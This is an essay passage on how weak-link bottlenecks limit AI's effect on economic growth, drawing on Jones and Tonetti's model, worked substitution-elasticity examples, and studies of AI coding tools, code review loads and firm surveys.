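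If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a share s of all income, output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, roughly what a person could do remotely at a computer, earns about a third of US income. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, an infinite supply of that work would raise output by only about 19% (they give 18%). If the share were 95%, output would be 3.6 times as high, so most of the gain comes from removing the last few bottlenecks.

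Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. If it continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In a later version Jones presented in May 2026, it reaches 13%. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic".

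Many economists find the general conclusion convincing anyway. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly but forecasts little extra growth for at least a decade. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones considers possible.

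Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had frozen the set of automated tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth. This suggests that most of the growth came from giving machines new kinds of work. By the same logic, running more copies of a model would raise output much less than developing a model that can do additional tasks. Firms can also redesign work to avoid a bottleneck, as Soviet aircraft factories did when they replaced hand shaping with stamping. An elasticity estimated from past production may therefore understate how much firms would change their methods if one kind of labour became almost free.

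### When skilled labour grows tenfold

A small example shows how much depends on σ. In an imaginary factory, skilled staff earn a third of all income, and machinery and management earn the rest. If skilled labour grows by a factor A while machinery and management stay fixed, output grows by a factor of

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ),

where θ is the share of skilled labour, here one third, and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, use the same formula to follow AI's effects from one stage of software production to the next.

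If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and ten times as much skilled labour multiplies output by 1 / (0.033 + 0.667), or 1.43. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and the same increase in skilled labour multiplies output by (1.054 + 0.667)², or 2.96.

| Growth in skilled labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.20× | 1.30× |
| 10× | 1.43× | 2.96× |
| 100× | 1.49× | 16× |
| Unlimited | 1.50× | Unlimited |

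The two cases hardly differ when skilled labour doubles, but when it grows a hundredfold, one factory produces more than ten times as much as the other. Modest increases would therefore provide little evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

The historical record is also a flawed baseline because machinery grew alongside the workforce. South Korea increased its engineers and technicians about tenfold in twenty years while it built steelworks, shipyards and petrochemical plants to employ them. At the illustrative growth rate of 7.5-fold a year, the number of AI workers would increase tenfold in about 14 months. Few companies could build a large factory or train many managers in that time, so the assumption that everything else stays fixed is much more realistic for AI copies than it was for Korean engineers.

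In the factory with σ at 0.5, increasing skilled labour from ten times to a hundred times its original level raises output by less than 5%. Doubling the machinery and management instead would raise it by 91%, so the owner should stop adding skilled labour long before it has grown a hundredfold.

The result also depends on how scarce skill was at the start. If skilled staff were so hard to find that they earned 80% of the factory's income, ten times as many of them would multiply output by 3.6 even with σ at 0.5. So the argument's conclusion partly holds despite the weak-link objection, because ending a severe shortage of skill can raise output a lot before something else becomes scarce.

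### How companies have absorbed AI work

Software is the best place to look for such bottlenecks, since AI already writes much of the code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied asked for twice as many completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so it is close to a best case.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and other reasonable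 methods give smaller effects.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which increased 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, leaving each with about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Overloaded Soviet instructors faced much the same problem but had no machine to pass the work to. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but only weak evidence about defects that take longer to appear.

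Spending at the company also fits the weak-link pattern. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Part of the contrast arises because the tool was new in July, so spending started from a low base.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before most people had access to such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools about half a year after adoption.

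| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The effect shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues use this pattern to calculate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

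Comparing 180% more commits with 30% more releases is slightly unfair, because the first figure includes autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%. Counting releases may also miss some of the gain, since a release can contain more than it used to. But Demirer and colleagues also found that developers published more new apps on four large app marketplaces, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users need more time to find them.

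The two studies disagree about why the gains grew over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopters produced about 1.5 times as much after three months and twice as much after nine, and developers' accumulated use of the tools accounted for most of the gain. If people need most of a year to learn how to work with AI, teaching time is again a limit, though a much shorter one. Demirer and colleagues instead credit better models, because output among early users of Claude Code, one of the tools, rose sharply after a new model came out. He and colleagues could not separate the effects of new models and growing use, so their evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

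*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a newer study that surveyed developers, also finds that AI-assisted code is being produced faster than people can review it. It describes a dispute over whether people should review code at all. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". So the limit that human review places on output is partly a choice about who is responsible when something fails, and a company can remove it quickly if it accepts the risk.

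Outside software, the evidence is thinner. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that organizations were using AI in more business functions. Eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had contributed to their organization's operating profit was almost the same as a year earlier. That share doesn't show whether the contribution grew at organizations already reporting one, and respondents were judging their own employers.

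IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports on a survey that drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Only 3% reported expanding the use of agents in manufacturing, compared with 12% in IT. The industries that catch-up economies built are therefore among those where AI workers have been tried least so far.

### Three uses of the baseline

The human record is most useful for comparing how fast the supply of skilled labour can grow. Weak links do not affect this comparison, and neither does whether skill, capital or demand held back past industrializations. Korea's engineers, for example, count towards its supply whether or not they raised output. The lack of jobs matters a little, because it means the record understates how fast schools could have trained people.

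Objections about what copies can do weaken the comparison much more. An engineer designs a pump, visits the workshop and argues with the supplier, while a copy may be able to do only the design. In that case, growth in the number of copies should be compared with growth in hours of design work, not in the number of engineers. For tasks that copies can do reliably, the supply of AI work is growing several times as fast as any sustained buildup of a human workforce.

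The human record is least useful as a baseline for forecasting output, because every objection applies. Even in Japan, the number of engineers was a poor guide to production, since output per engineer fell in four of the six industries that Uchida examined. A forecast needs estimates of what share of the work copies can do, how easily that work replaces other inputs, and how fast machinery and management can grow. If skilled work grows ten times as fast as it did in Korea, that alone gives no reason to expect output to grow ten times as fast.

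The third use is to judge how much time institutions have to adapt. The Soviet government took two years to correct its mistake of cutting all factory-school courses to six months. If the number of engineers in a country grows 10 to 15% a year, it rises by 21 to 32% in two years. The number of AI workers would rise about sixfold in two years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and 56-fold if it grew 7.5-fold a year. A government that took two years to correct a mistake about AI workers would therefore have to correct it across a much larger workforce.

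Weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly every essential task has to improve before output can grow quickly. But Jones points out that they may bring the risks forward, since someone who uses AI to break a single essential link, such as the financial system, can do great harm. Shared errors add to the risk if many institutions depend on the same model. The limits on what copies can do are a better reason than weak links to expect more time, at least in physical work.

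Institutions can also react too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. A country that had closed its training programmes would now be short of radiologists and would need years to train new ones.
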